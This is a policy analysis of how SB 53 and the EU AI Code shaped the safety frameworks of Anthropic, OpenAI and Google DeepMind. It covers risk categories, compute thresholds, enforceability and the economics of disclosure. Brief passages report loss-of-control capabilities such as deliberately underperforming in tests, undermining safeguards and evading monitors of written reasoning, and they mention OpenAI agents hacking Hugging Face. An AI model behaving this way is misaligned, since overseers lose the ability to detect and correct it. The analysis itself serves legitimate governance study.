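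The Frontier Governance Framework brought the heading back a year later. For cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability with examples and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It does neither for harmful manipulation, calling its approach "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area" and arguing that monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluations before release. OpenAI took essentially the same position when it removed the category.

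OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. An influence operation needs fake accounts, money and an audience as well as a persuasive model, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can look for such operations among its users. But monitoring starts only once people can use the model, so it can't show before release whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one. It also finds only the campaigns that investigators recognise, and if someone steals the model's weights and runs a copy elsewhere, the lab can't monitor that copy. A lab can both test for persuasiveness before release and monitor use afterwards, as labs already do for cyberattacks.

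The nascency argument is weaker, since OpenAI had run persuasion tests and published ratings well before the law required anything. OpenAI's definition also omits part of the Code's. It covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which are the cases monitoring suits best. The Code also covers a model that deceives a few people who make important decisions, such as ministers or bank executives. One such conversation would be very hard to find among millions.

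On the public evidence, the Code led OpenAI to restore a heading but not the tests. This comes close to surface compliance, though OpenAI openly describes its approach as unfinished. For the purposes of the Code, the public document is only a summary, and the full framework, which goes to the AI Office, may contain more. If it doesn't, the office has a clear case to take up, because the Code requires measurable tiers for each of its named risks.

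Google DeepMind went further by testing for the risk it added. In September 2025, seven weeks after the European duties began, it added harmful manipulation as a risk category, with a capability threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Two months later, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro gave a test result for the category and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. However, the company's researchers had already published persuasion experiments with human participants in March 2024. The Code may have prompted Google to attach a threshold to research it had already begun.

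When Anthropic announced its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, it listed the risks covered as cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. Its transparency page of 23 July 2026 describes the same framework in almost the same sentence, but adds "harmful manipulation" to the end of the list. Anthropic may have amended the framework in between. Or the framework may have covered manipulation from the start, and Anthropic may have left it out of the announcement because the announcement was about SB 53, which does not require frameworks to cover it.

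The framework's version history would show which explanation is right, since SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes publicly. Either way, the harmful manipulation category probably comes from the Code, because California does not require it and Anthropic's voluntary thresholds do not include it. On its transparency page, Anthropic mentions work on deception, fraud and election integrity, but no evaluation specifically for harmful manipulation. There is therefore much stronger evidence that Anthropic added the category than that it added a test for it.

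### Risks that the law added or kept

The claim that reporting narrows safety work also has a direct counterexample. As of July 2026, Anthropic's voluntary thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its compliance framework also covers radiological and nuclear threats and cyber offence, with tiers for models that could, for example, attack a hospital's network.

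The law affected each of these risks differently. Anthropic already tested its models for hacking ability without a formal threshold, and it still lists cybersecurity among the subjects it studies outside its voluntary thresholds. The compliance framework turned this existing work into a formal category. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds included nuclear and radiological threats in May 2025. The company dropped them when it rewrote the policy in 2026, but the compliance framework kept them on its list of risks. A law can therefore have an effect without any visible change, and a comparison based only on new categories would leave that effect out.

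OpenAI's treatment of nuclear risk is more limited. The heading in its compliance framework covers all CBRN threats, but the two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI says that the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. These are better reasons for not testing than those it gives for manipulation, because a company can't lawfully write a test on classified weapon designs. It could still test whether a model helps with some of the unclassified steps, such as evading controls on nuclear materials. OpenAI says it will continue to research threat models and consult national security bodies.

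OpenAI's treatment of loss of control has changed more. In April 2025 the Preparedness Framework set thresholds for AI self-improvement but left related abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining safeguards, as subjects for research. The compliance framework includes these abilities in its tiers. A model reaches the second tier when it does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory as well, but the second tier describes specific behaviour that testers can look for, unlike the entry for manipulation.

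### Child safety, emotional reliance and discrimination

Many of the harms a chatbot can cause are on neither list. A model may respond badly to a child, encourage a lonely user to depend on it, or judge job applicants differently by ethnicity. SB 53 does not cover these harms because they affect people one at a time. In Europe, they appear in a lab's safety report only if the lab identifies them as systemic risks. If reporting drew effort away from unlisted risks, the effect would likely show up in these areas.

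The system cards show no sign that labs have stopped measuring risks that SB 53 doesn't cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published a month after the law took effect, includes evaluations of user wellbeing as well as tests of safeguards, honesty and alignment. In July 2026 the company still listed discrimination, child safety and election integrity among the risks it studies. It also said that external experts test its models against its usage policy, whose prohibitions include fraud and incitement to violence.

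OpenAI also added tests for risks that neither California's law nor the Code names. In October 2025, it announced that its standard safety tests for new models would cover emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies as well as suicide and self-harm. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. The lawsuit and the publicity around it are a more likely cause of the new tests than any reporting law.

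This evidence rules out the strongest version of the claim, that labs stop testing for whatever they don't have to report, but it can't rule out that they test for it less. In the example of the lab with ten researchers, the number working on unlisted risks fell from five to two. That lab's system card would still have a section on child safety, perhaps with fewer and older test questions. To detect such a decline, a researcher would need the number of staff, the budget or the number of test cases for each risk over several years, and neither SB 53 nor the Code requires labs to publish those figures.

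### Models below the computing threshold

SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that public estimates of the company's training computation have typically been too high. So the law may not have required a report on many models that people would regard as frontier models.

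SB 53 counts the first training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the company's figure already includes this later training, so counting it does not appear to bring these models back within the law. The post also quotes the company as having used "considerably less" than 10^26 in many cases.

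Earlier training could still affect whether the law covers a model, because the statute also counts material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose a lab uses 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model falls outside the law. If the lab then trains the same model for another 2 × 10^25 operations and releases it under a new name, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the new version. Counting only the latest round of training would wrongly make the new version seem exempt. A lab that releases several updates a year from one base model therefore has to keep a running total.

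Outsiders can only guess which Claude models exceeded the threshold. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did, that Opus 5.5 probably did, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0 did not. He had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. If a careful observer can be wrong by a factor of three or more, nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report is a violation, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish the training compute figures that would settle it.

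If Nesov's guess is right, SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic published a detailed system card anyway. The company says it publishes one for each new model family. For Claude Mythos Preview, which probably exceeded SB 53's threshold, Anthropic (2026) reported on tests under both its voluntary policy and its compliance framework. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, so it still needs a compliance framework.

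Habit and European law are two possible explanations for the cards on smaller models. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 needs a model report for the AI Office even though California law requires nothing. OpenAI applies its compliance framework to any model that either jurisdiction covers, and its Preparedness Framework does not depend on a computing threshold. The European report is mostly confidential, so for a model between the two thresholds, the public depends largely on what the lab chooses to publish.

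This makes SB 53's effect harder to measure from Anthropic's system cards. If the card for a model below the threshold became more thorough in 2026, SB 53 can't have required the change. Such models could serve as a comparison group. If only the cards for models above the threshold improved, SB 53 would be a plausible cause. But a lab probably uses the same tests and templates for both groups, and any improvements that spread from models above the threshold to those below it would hide the law's effect.

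A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Kaplan writes that capabilities have grown in recent years mostly because of algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to train a model. In Nesov's rough example, a model like Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods are about three times as efficient. A lab could then build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, exactly at SB 53's limit, and a further small improvement would bring it below that limit.

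OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A more efficient training method can improve the loss without using more computation, so the loss can reflect progress that a computation threshold would miss. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A legal threshold based on pretraining loss alone would therefore miss dangerous abilities that a model gains in that stage, while SB 53 at least counts the computation spent on them.

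California's legislators knowingly left some models out of the bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, they narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, excluding foundation models below the computing threshold and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. In the statute's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require more legislation.

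The California Department of Technology is collecting public comments on what should count as a frontier model and a frontier developer. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) go further by calling for state standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted them without a computing threshold, a lab could no longer avoid required testing by training its models more efficiently.

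## What labs promise once their words can be enforced

SB 53 has each large developer write its own safety framework and penalises developers that don't follow theirs. The law also penalises materially false or misleading statements. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, this rule covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the rule also covers claims about implementing and complying with their frameworks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

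Before passing the bill, legislators lowered its maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to the California Assembly analysis. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the exemption as covering statements. A lab that honestly misjudges what its model can do therefore has a defence, but a lab that promised a test and didn't run it probably can't use that defence, however good its reason.

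### The case that enforcement rewards vagueness

The argument that this design encourages vague promises has four premises:

1. A lab decides how specific its framework is, because SB 53 asks only how the lab approaches each topic.
2. A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, and the attorney general can more easily prove the breach.
3. A lab can't be sure of keeping a specific promise, because models, tests and release dates change within months.
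4. A vague framework costs the lab little, as long as it covers every topic.

If all four are true, a lab reduces its legal risk by promising less than it plans to do. Suppose it intends to run three biology tests before every release, with 100 attempts at each task. If its framework says so and a server failure cuts one test to 80 attempts, the lab has broken its promise. If the framework says that the lab "assesses biological risk using appropriate methods", 80 attempts comply, and ten might too. The lab may run the same tests this year under either wording, but the vague wording lets it cut them later, when a release is urgent, without breaking a promise.

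Anthropic's early experience supports the third premise. In a 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better compliance tracking. No regulator could fine it at the time. If a compliance framework contained the same promises today, each lapse could be a violation, and publishing the review would give the state evidence of it.

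However, the fine alone gives labs little reason to be vague. A lab with ten releases a year and a 5 per cent chance of missing a promised detail in each would expect one violation every two years. At the maximum penalty, its fines would average $500,000 a year, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably matter more.

The rule on false statements may also discourage openness. In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argues that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk because silence is safer than a statement a court might find misleading. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but less so for transparency reports, where a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments and their results. A lab can protect itself in these reports by hedging or by testing more thoroughly, because a confident claim based on a shallow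 test is easier to attack as misleading.

### What a vague promise costs

The fourth premise is doubtful, because customers, regulators and staff also read these documents. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments when it dropped a promise they had thought binding. Staff may also respond to specific practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), says that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei writes that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, so this is weak evidence of how well it works, but competition for researchers does give a lab a reason to be precise about what it does.

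The EU also limits how vague labs can be, since a lab that signed the EU's Code must give the AI Office measurable capability tiers, even if the public sees only a summary.

SB 53 makes it harder for a lab to quietly abandon its safety commitments. Before 2026, a lab could shorten its framework without explanation or stop publishing one. A large developer can still drop a biology test, but it now has to announce the change and give a reason. The law sets no standard for how good the reason must be.

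So enforcement probably makes only some parts of a framework vaguer. A lab risks little by being exact about things it controls, such as how often it reviews a document, but it risks more by promising a particular test or safeguard that may turn out to be impractical.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An accusation against OpenAI less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect shows how much can depend on one sentence. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but adds that there was no definitive evidence the model reached that threshold. OpenAI called this a precautionary approach in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

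The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's release broke California's law. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

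OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its safety report, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to work alone on a long task. But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report.

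The Midas Project holds that the High rating was enough to require the safeguards, while OpenAI holds that the model also had to be capable of long-range autonomy. According to the system card's introduction, the model can take on long-running tasks involving research and tool use, so OpenAI's reading helps it only if long-range autonomy means more than that.

OpenAI may have strengthened its legal position by admitting that its wording was ambiguous, because a breach is harder to prove when the promise has two reasonable meanings. This supports the second premise of the argument for vagueness, although nothing suggests that OpenAI was unclear on purpose. The clarification is also awkward, because a lab that explains its framework in the same document that reports on a release is interpreting the rule while applying it.

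The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can. Five days after the release, Fortune reported an allegation and a denial, not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, leaves out the disputed link between a high cyber rating and safeguards against deception or sabotage. It treats loss of control as a separate risk with its own tiers and promises "appropriate" mitigations. Even if the Preparedness Framework keeps the link, anyone making a similar complaint would now have to show that this voluntary document is legally binding too.

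A second dispute arose in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must add safeguards before continuing development. The founder of the Midas Project agreed. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's compliance framework describes similar abilities, but no rule in that document specifically halts development when a model reaches it. Under the compliance framework, OpenAI can't put a model on the market without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is.

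### Two documents at each company

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a voluntary policy and a compliance framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the risks it considers most serious and will deal with other legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI similarly explains that its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and may define catastrophic risk differently from the compliance framework.

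The table compares Anthropic's voluntary policy, as it stood in July 2026, with OpenAI's compliance framework.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Models that SB 53 or the EU AI Act covers, if OpenAI has released them; "in some cases" internal use |
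| Severe risk | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Control of changes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves | The legal function oversees the process; board-level bodies receive material changes for oversight |
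| Publication of changes | On or before the day they take effect | Within 30 days, for material changes |

Because the two documents come from different companies, the table can't show that the law caused the differences. The wording within OpenAI's document is better evidence. OpenAI says it "will" assess the framework at least once a year and "will" decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It also commits to publishing material changes within 30 days. These promises follow deadlines that California or the EU had already set, so OpenAI gave up little by making them.

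The language about testing is looser. OpenAI firmly commits to having its models "undergo" a set of evaluations before deployment, but the document doesn't specify the tests or the number of attempts. The company estimates risks with its tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it makes a "holistic judgment" from all the available evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some of this flexibility is sensible, since a fixed list of tests soon becomes outdated. But an attorney general could enforce little more than the promise to run some evaluations.

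OpenAI's definition of severe harm also differs slightly from the law's. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts both deaths and serious injuries towards the total of 50, while OpenAI's figure covers only deaths. The figure is an example of severe harm, so the definition doesn't exclude mass injuries, but a tester who relied on the number alone could overlook them.

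It makes sense for the legal team to control the update process, because a court may read the framework. Safety staff can propose changes and join the discussion, but the legal team also decides which updates keep the framework "state-of-the-art", which is partly a technical question about how to test models. If a new elicitation method makes an old test obsolete, an engineer will probably first ask whether the new method works, while a lawyer has to ask whether the company can always keep a promise to use it.

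The rule on false statements covers what a lab says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, including a separate voluntary policy, so a lab could break the law by describing tests there that it doesn't run. Abandoning a sincere promise doesn't break this rule, because the promise wasn't false when the lab made it. The main legal benefit of separating the documents is therefore that the lab can change its mind about voluntary promises more safely.

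How far this protection goes is unclear. OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices, and the compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. A prosecutor could cite both passages to argue that parts of the voluntary document are also binding.

### From if-then commitments to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy on 24 February 2026, two months after publishing its compliance framework. The earlier versions consisted mainly of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would pause development or deployment if a model reached a capability threshold and the company lacked the specified safeguards. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax the safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

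Version 3.0 separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do regardless of others. Anthropic recommends that any company with a model that could greatly speed up AI research make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development activity and systematic tests of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't promise to wait until it can make that argument. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

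A lab may be more willing to set a measurable target when missing it would be embarrassing but not illegal. Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls public but not "hard commitments". In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that performed at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the goal had a deadline and a measurable standard, which many binding promises lack.

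The policy also introduced Anthropic's regular Risk Reports. Each one has to:

- describe the main threats, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards
- estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it
- account for departures from the practices that the previous report described.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report too. The contents pages of the August *Risk Report* (2026) list sections on unreleased models and on changes to the policy since the last report.

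This changes what the tests are for. Under the old policy, they mattered mainly for showing whether a model had crossed a threshold. A Risk Report assesses how large the risk is, so a result well below the threshold still matters. However, the new policy does little to ensure that the reports are good. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review is compulsory only in narrow cases.

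### How the old commitments shaped the work

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how the earlier promises affected what Anthropic's staff worked on. He considers jailbreak protection a partial success. Filters against dangerous chemistry and biology requests needed work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have made them as robust without a published commitment. He is less sure that the filters deserved so much attention.

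Karnofsky thinks the policy led the company to concentrate its security work on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that this displaced many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort towards the named task.

The policy affected testing in a similar way. It originally required Anthropic to repeat its comprehensive evaluations every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024, explaining that the short deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

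Karnofsky was most concerned that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that its models had crossed the next thresholds. Crossing them implied a need for protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought the company could achieve in time only by pausing, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

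The old reporting duties had at least one good effect. When Anthropic activated stronger safeguards in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it considered them adequate. Karnofsky writes that staff who later proposed changes to the safeguards were often told that the company would have to explain those changes in the next update. This discouraged changes that increased risk, but did not forbid them.

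### Did legal exposure cause the rewrite?

Anthropic and Karnofsky give three main reasons for the new policy. The first is the fear of falling behind competitors that don't pause. The second is that thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The third is that governments had shown little interest in making such safeguards compulsory, though Karnofsky had hoped they would.

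Some evidence for the second reason predates the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, two weeks earlier, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold.

The law could still have played a part. A company that expects a court to read its promises has good reason to replace "we will pause" with "we recommend". A footnote in the new policy also mentions SB 53 and excludes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk from the voluntary document.

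However, Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. The European AI Act was already law by then, so legal concerns may still have played a part. But Anthropic stood to lose far more by keeping its promise to pause than by being fined for breaking it. Even the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53 takes in more revenue in a day than the law's maximum fine for one violation.

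Legal exposure is therefore a more likely reason for the separate compliance framework than for the changes to the voluntary policy. The framework let Anthropic weaken the voluntary policy with less legal risk, but competition and the difficulty of meeting the old safeguards were reason enough to do so. Karnofsky was defending a policy he had helped write for his employer, so his account deserves some caution. His criticisms of the old policy are still useful evidence, because he describes pressures that a company would not normally make public.

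### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the changes Anthropic made in four revisions between April and July 2026. Some strengthened outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Another change reduced scrutiny inside the company. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, while in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees.

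The threshold for automated AI research changed most. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified progress. Suppose that in a normal year computation triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve that, because progress also depends on computation and other things.

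Version 3.4 then excluded cases in which AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. These definitions are far more precise than the old policy's "dramatic acceleration". They are also harder to test, because the company has to measure its whole rate of progress and estimate how much of it comes from AI, which no single benchmark can do.

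In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day before the filing, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models crossed it by July.

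The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that honest assessments would be easier once they no longer triggered a pause. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required safeguards that he considered out of reach. But the models had also become much more capable, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons not to mislead investors. The case supports his argument but doesn't isolate the effect of the new policy.

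On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since version 3.1, the policy had been explicit that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic held back models nine months after it removed the promise to do so, which suggests that a lab's written commitments are a poor guide to how cautious it will be. But a voluntary pause is easier to end, because California can't penalise Anthropic under SB 53 simply for resuming releases unless the company's compliance framework separately requires the pause.

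## Why a lab might choose not to test

The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic was about how to interpret results the company already had. A lab could avoid that pressure by never running the test, since it would then have nothing to declare, publish or act on. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, but their models describe ordinary products, so their conclusions apply to AI only where the models' assumptions also hold.

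### When silence gives bad news away

Even without a disclosure law, a seller may gain nothing by hiding bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave the label blank but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. A seller with any apples would say so to get a better price, so buyers assume that a box with a blank label is empty. By the same reasoning, buyers would take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number.

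When there are many sellers, those with the best products disclose first, which lowers the average quality of the products whose sellers stay silent. The sellers with the next best products then have a reason to disclose too, and so on until only those with the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman whose customers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable.

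If this applied to AI, reporting laws would be largely unnecessary. Everyone would know that five labs had run the same virus-planning test, four would publish their scores, and customers would assume that the fifth lab's score was the worst.

But the result holds only under strong conditions. Grossman assumes that statements are true, that buyers can check them for free, and that buyers know the seller has the information. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) adds several more, including that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that quality has a single dimension.

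Some of these conditions fail for AI. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A model's score on a fixed set of questions is like the diamond's weight, but a lab's claim that it tried hard to bring out the model's abilities is more like the doctor's claim because it is harder to check.

Market pressure to disclose a test result also depends on buyers caring about it. An apple buyer loses money on an empty box, but a company that buys a coding assistant loses nothing directly if the same model could help a stranger make a virus. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the lab's customers, so buyers penalize a lab less for silence about catastrophic risk than for silence about reliability.

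### When nobody knows whether there was a test

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) observed that managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. Unravelling can't explain this if investors know the managers have a forecast. But if investors aren't sure whether a forecast exists, silence is much safer. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that some silent sellers have nothing to disclose, and sellers with sufficiently bad news can pass for them.

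The size of this effect depends on how common testing is. Suppose the harm from different companies' products ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and half the companies have tested. Customers judge a silent company by the average harm among all silent companies, so a company that has tested will publish if its result is below that average. The cut-off is about 59. Companies with worse results stay silent and benefit from being grouped with the untested companies, whose average harm of 50 lowers the average for the silent group.

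In general the cut-off is 100 × (1 − √(1 − s)) / s, where s is the share of companies that have tested. It rises to 76 when 90 per cent have tested and to 91 when 99 per cent have. Full unravelling happens only when every company has tested and customers know it.

Before reporting became mandatory, outsiders usually couldn't see which tests a lab had run, so labs were in roughly the situation that Dye described. Mandatory reporting only partly changed this. In California, outsiders can notice a missing biology result if the lab promised a biology test in its framework, but not if the framework was vague.

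*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) points out that if the law requires sellers to answer truthfully, a buyer can make voluntary disclosure compulsory by asking whether they investigated and got bad news. SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't force a lab to answer a journalist's question. A lab that wants to hide a bad result therefore has to refuse to answer, which looks suspicious, while a lab that never ran the test can truthfully say so. To that extent, a ban on lying makes not testing more attractive than testing and hiding the result.

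### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A law that requires sellers to publish what they know changes how buyers interpret silence. If companies obey the law, a company that publishes nothing must not have tested its product. Buyers then treat the product as average rather than probably bad, and a company can get this treatment by choosing not to test.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) is the usual source for the finding that mandatory disclosure can make sellers gather less information. Dranove and Jin describe the testing in its model as costly, but Bar-Gill and Porat describe it as free. The result is more striking if testing is free. Without a disclosure duty, buyers would assume that every seller had tested, and they would take silence as a sign of bad results. With the duty, buyers can believe that a silent seller has not tested.

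Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied companies that each pay a different amount to learn how harmful their product is. Let h be the harm and π(h) the company's profit when customers know h. Under compulsory disclosure, a test is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]),

the average profit with known harm minus the profit when customers assume average harm. This is positive, because a company that knows the harm can set a better price. Under voluntary disclosure the test is worth more. The company publishes good results and hides bad ones, and customers also become more suspicious of companies that haven't tested.

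Suppose a product costs nothing to make and 100 − p customers would buy it at price p if it were harmless. Each customer deducts the expected harm, h, from what they will pay, so the company's best profit is (100 − h)²/4. The harm is equally likely to be 0 or 40. Profit is then 2,500 for a product known to be harmless, 900 for one known to be harmful, and 1,600 for an untested one under compulsory disclosure. Companies that test earn 1,700 on average, so the test is worth the difference of 100 between that and the profit on an untested product.

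Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the companies test. Of every four companies, two haven't tested and one is hiding a bad result, so customers expect a harm of 26.7 from a silent company, which earns 1,344. A company that tests earns 2,500 if the result is good and 1,344 if it hides a bad one, an average of 1,922. The test is therefore worth 578, the difference between 1,922 and 1,344. If the test costs 300, a company would run it under the voluntary rule but not under the compulsory one.

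Under compulsory disclosure, customers make better decisions because they see every result that exists, but fewer results exist. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either effect can be larger, so compulsory disclosure can help or hurt overall. They also assume that a company can't use the results to make its product safer. An AI lab often can, by adding filters or retraining its model, so it has a reason to test that their analysis leaves out.

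Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to compulsory disclosure. He found that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet have too strong an incentive to gather information, so a duty to disclose that reduces their testing can be an improvement. According to Bar-Gill and Porat, this result depends on the seller knowing no more than the buyer before investigating, and on the seller having all the bargaining power, so that it receives the full benefit of what it learns.

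In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies tend to test too little because they receive only part of the benefit of testing, exactly half when demand is a straight line, as in the example. Dangerous-capability tests seem closer to this case, and labs probably receive an even smaller share, because much of the benefit goes to people who never buy anything from them. Neither paper includes these bystanders.

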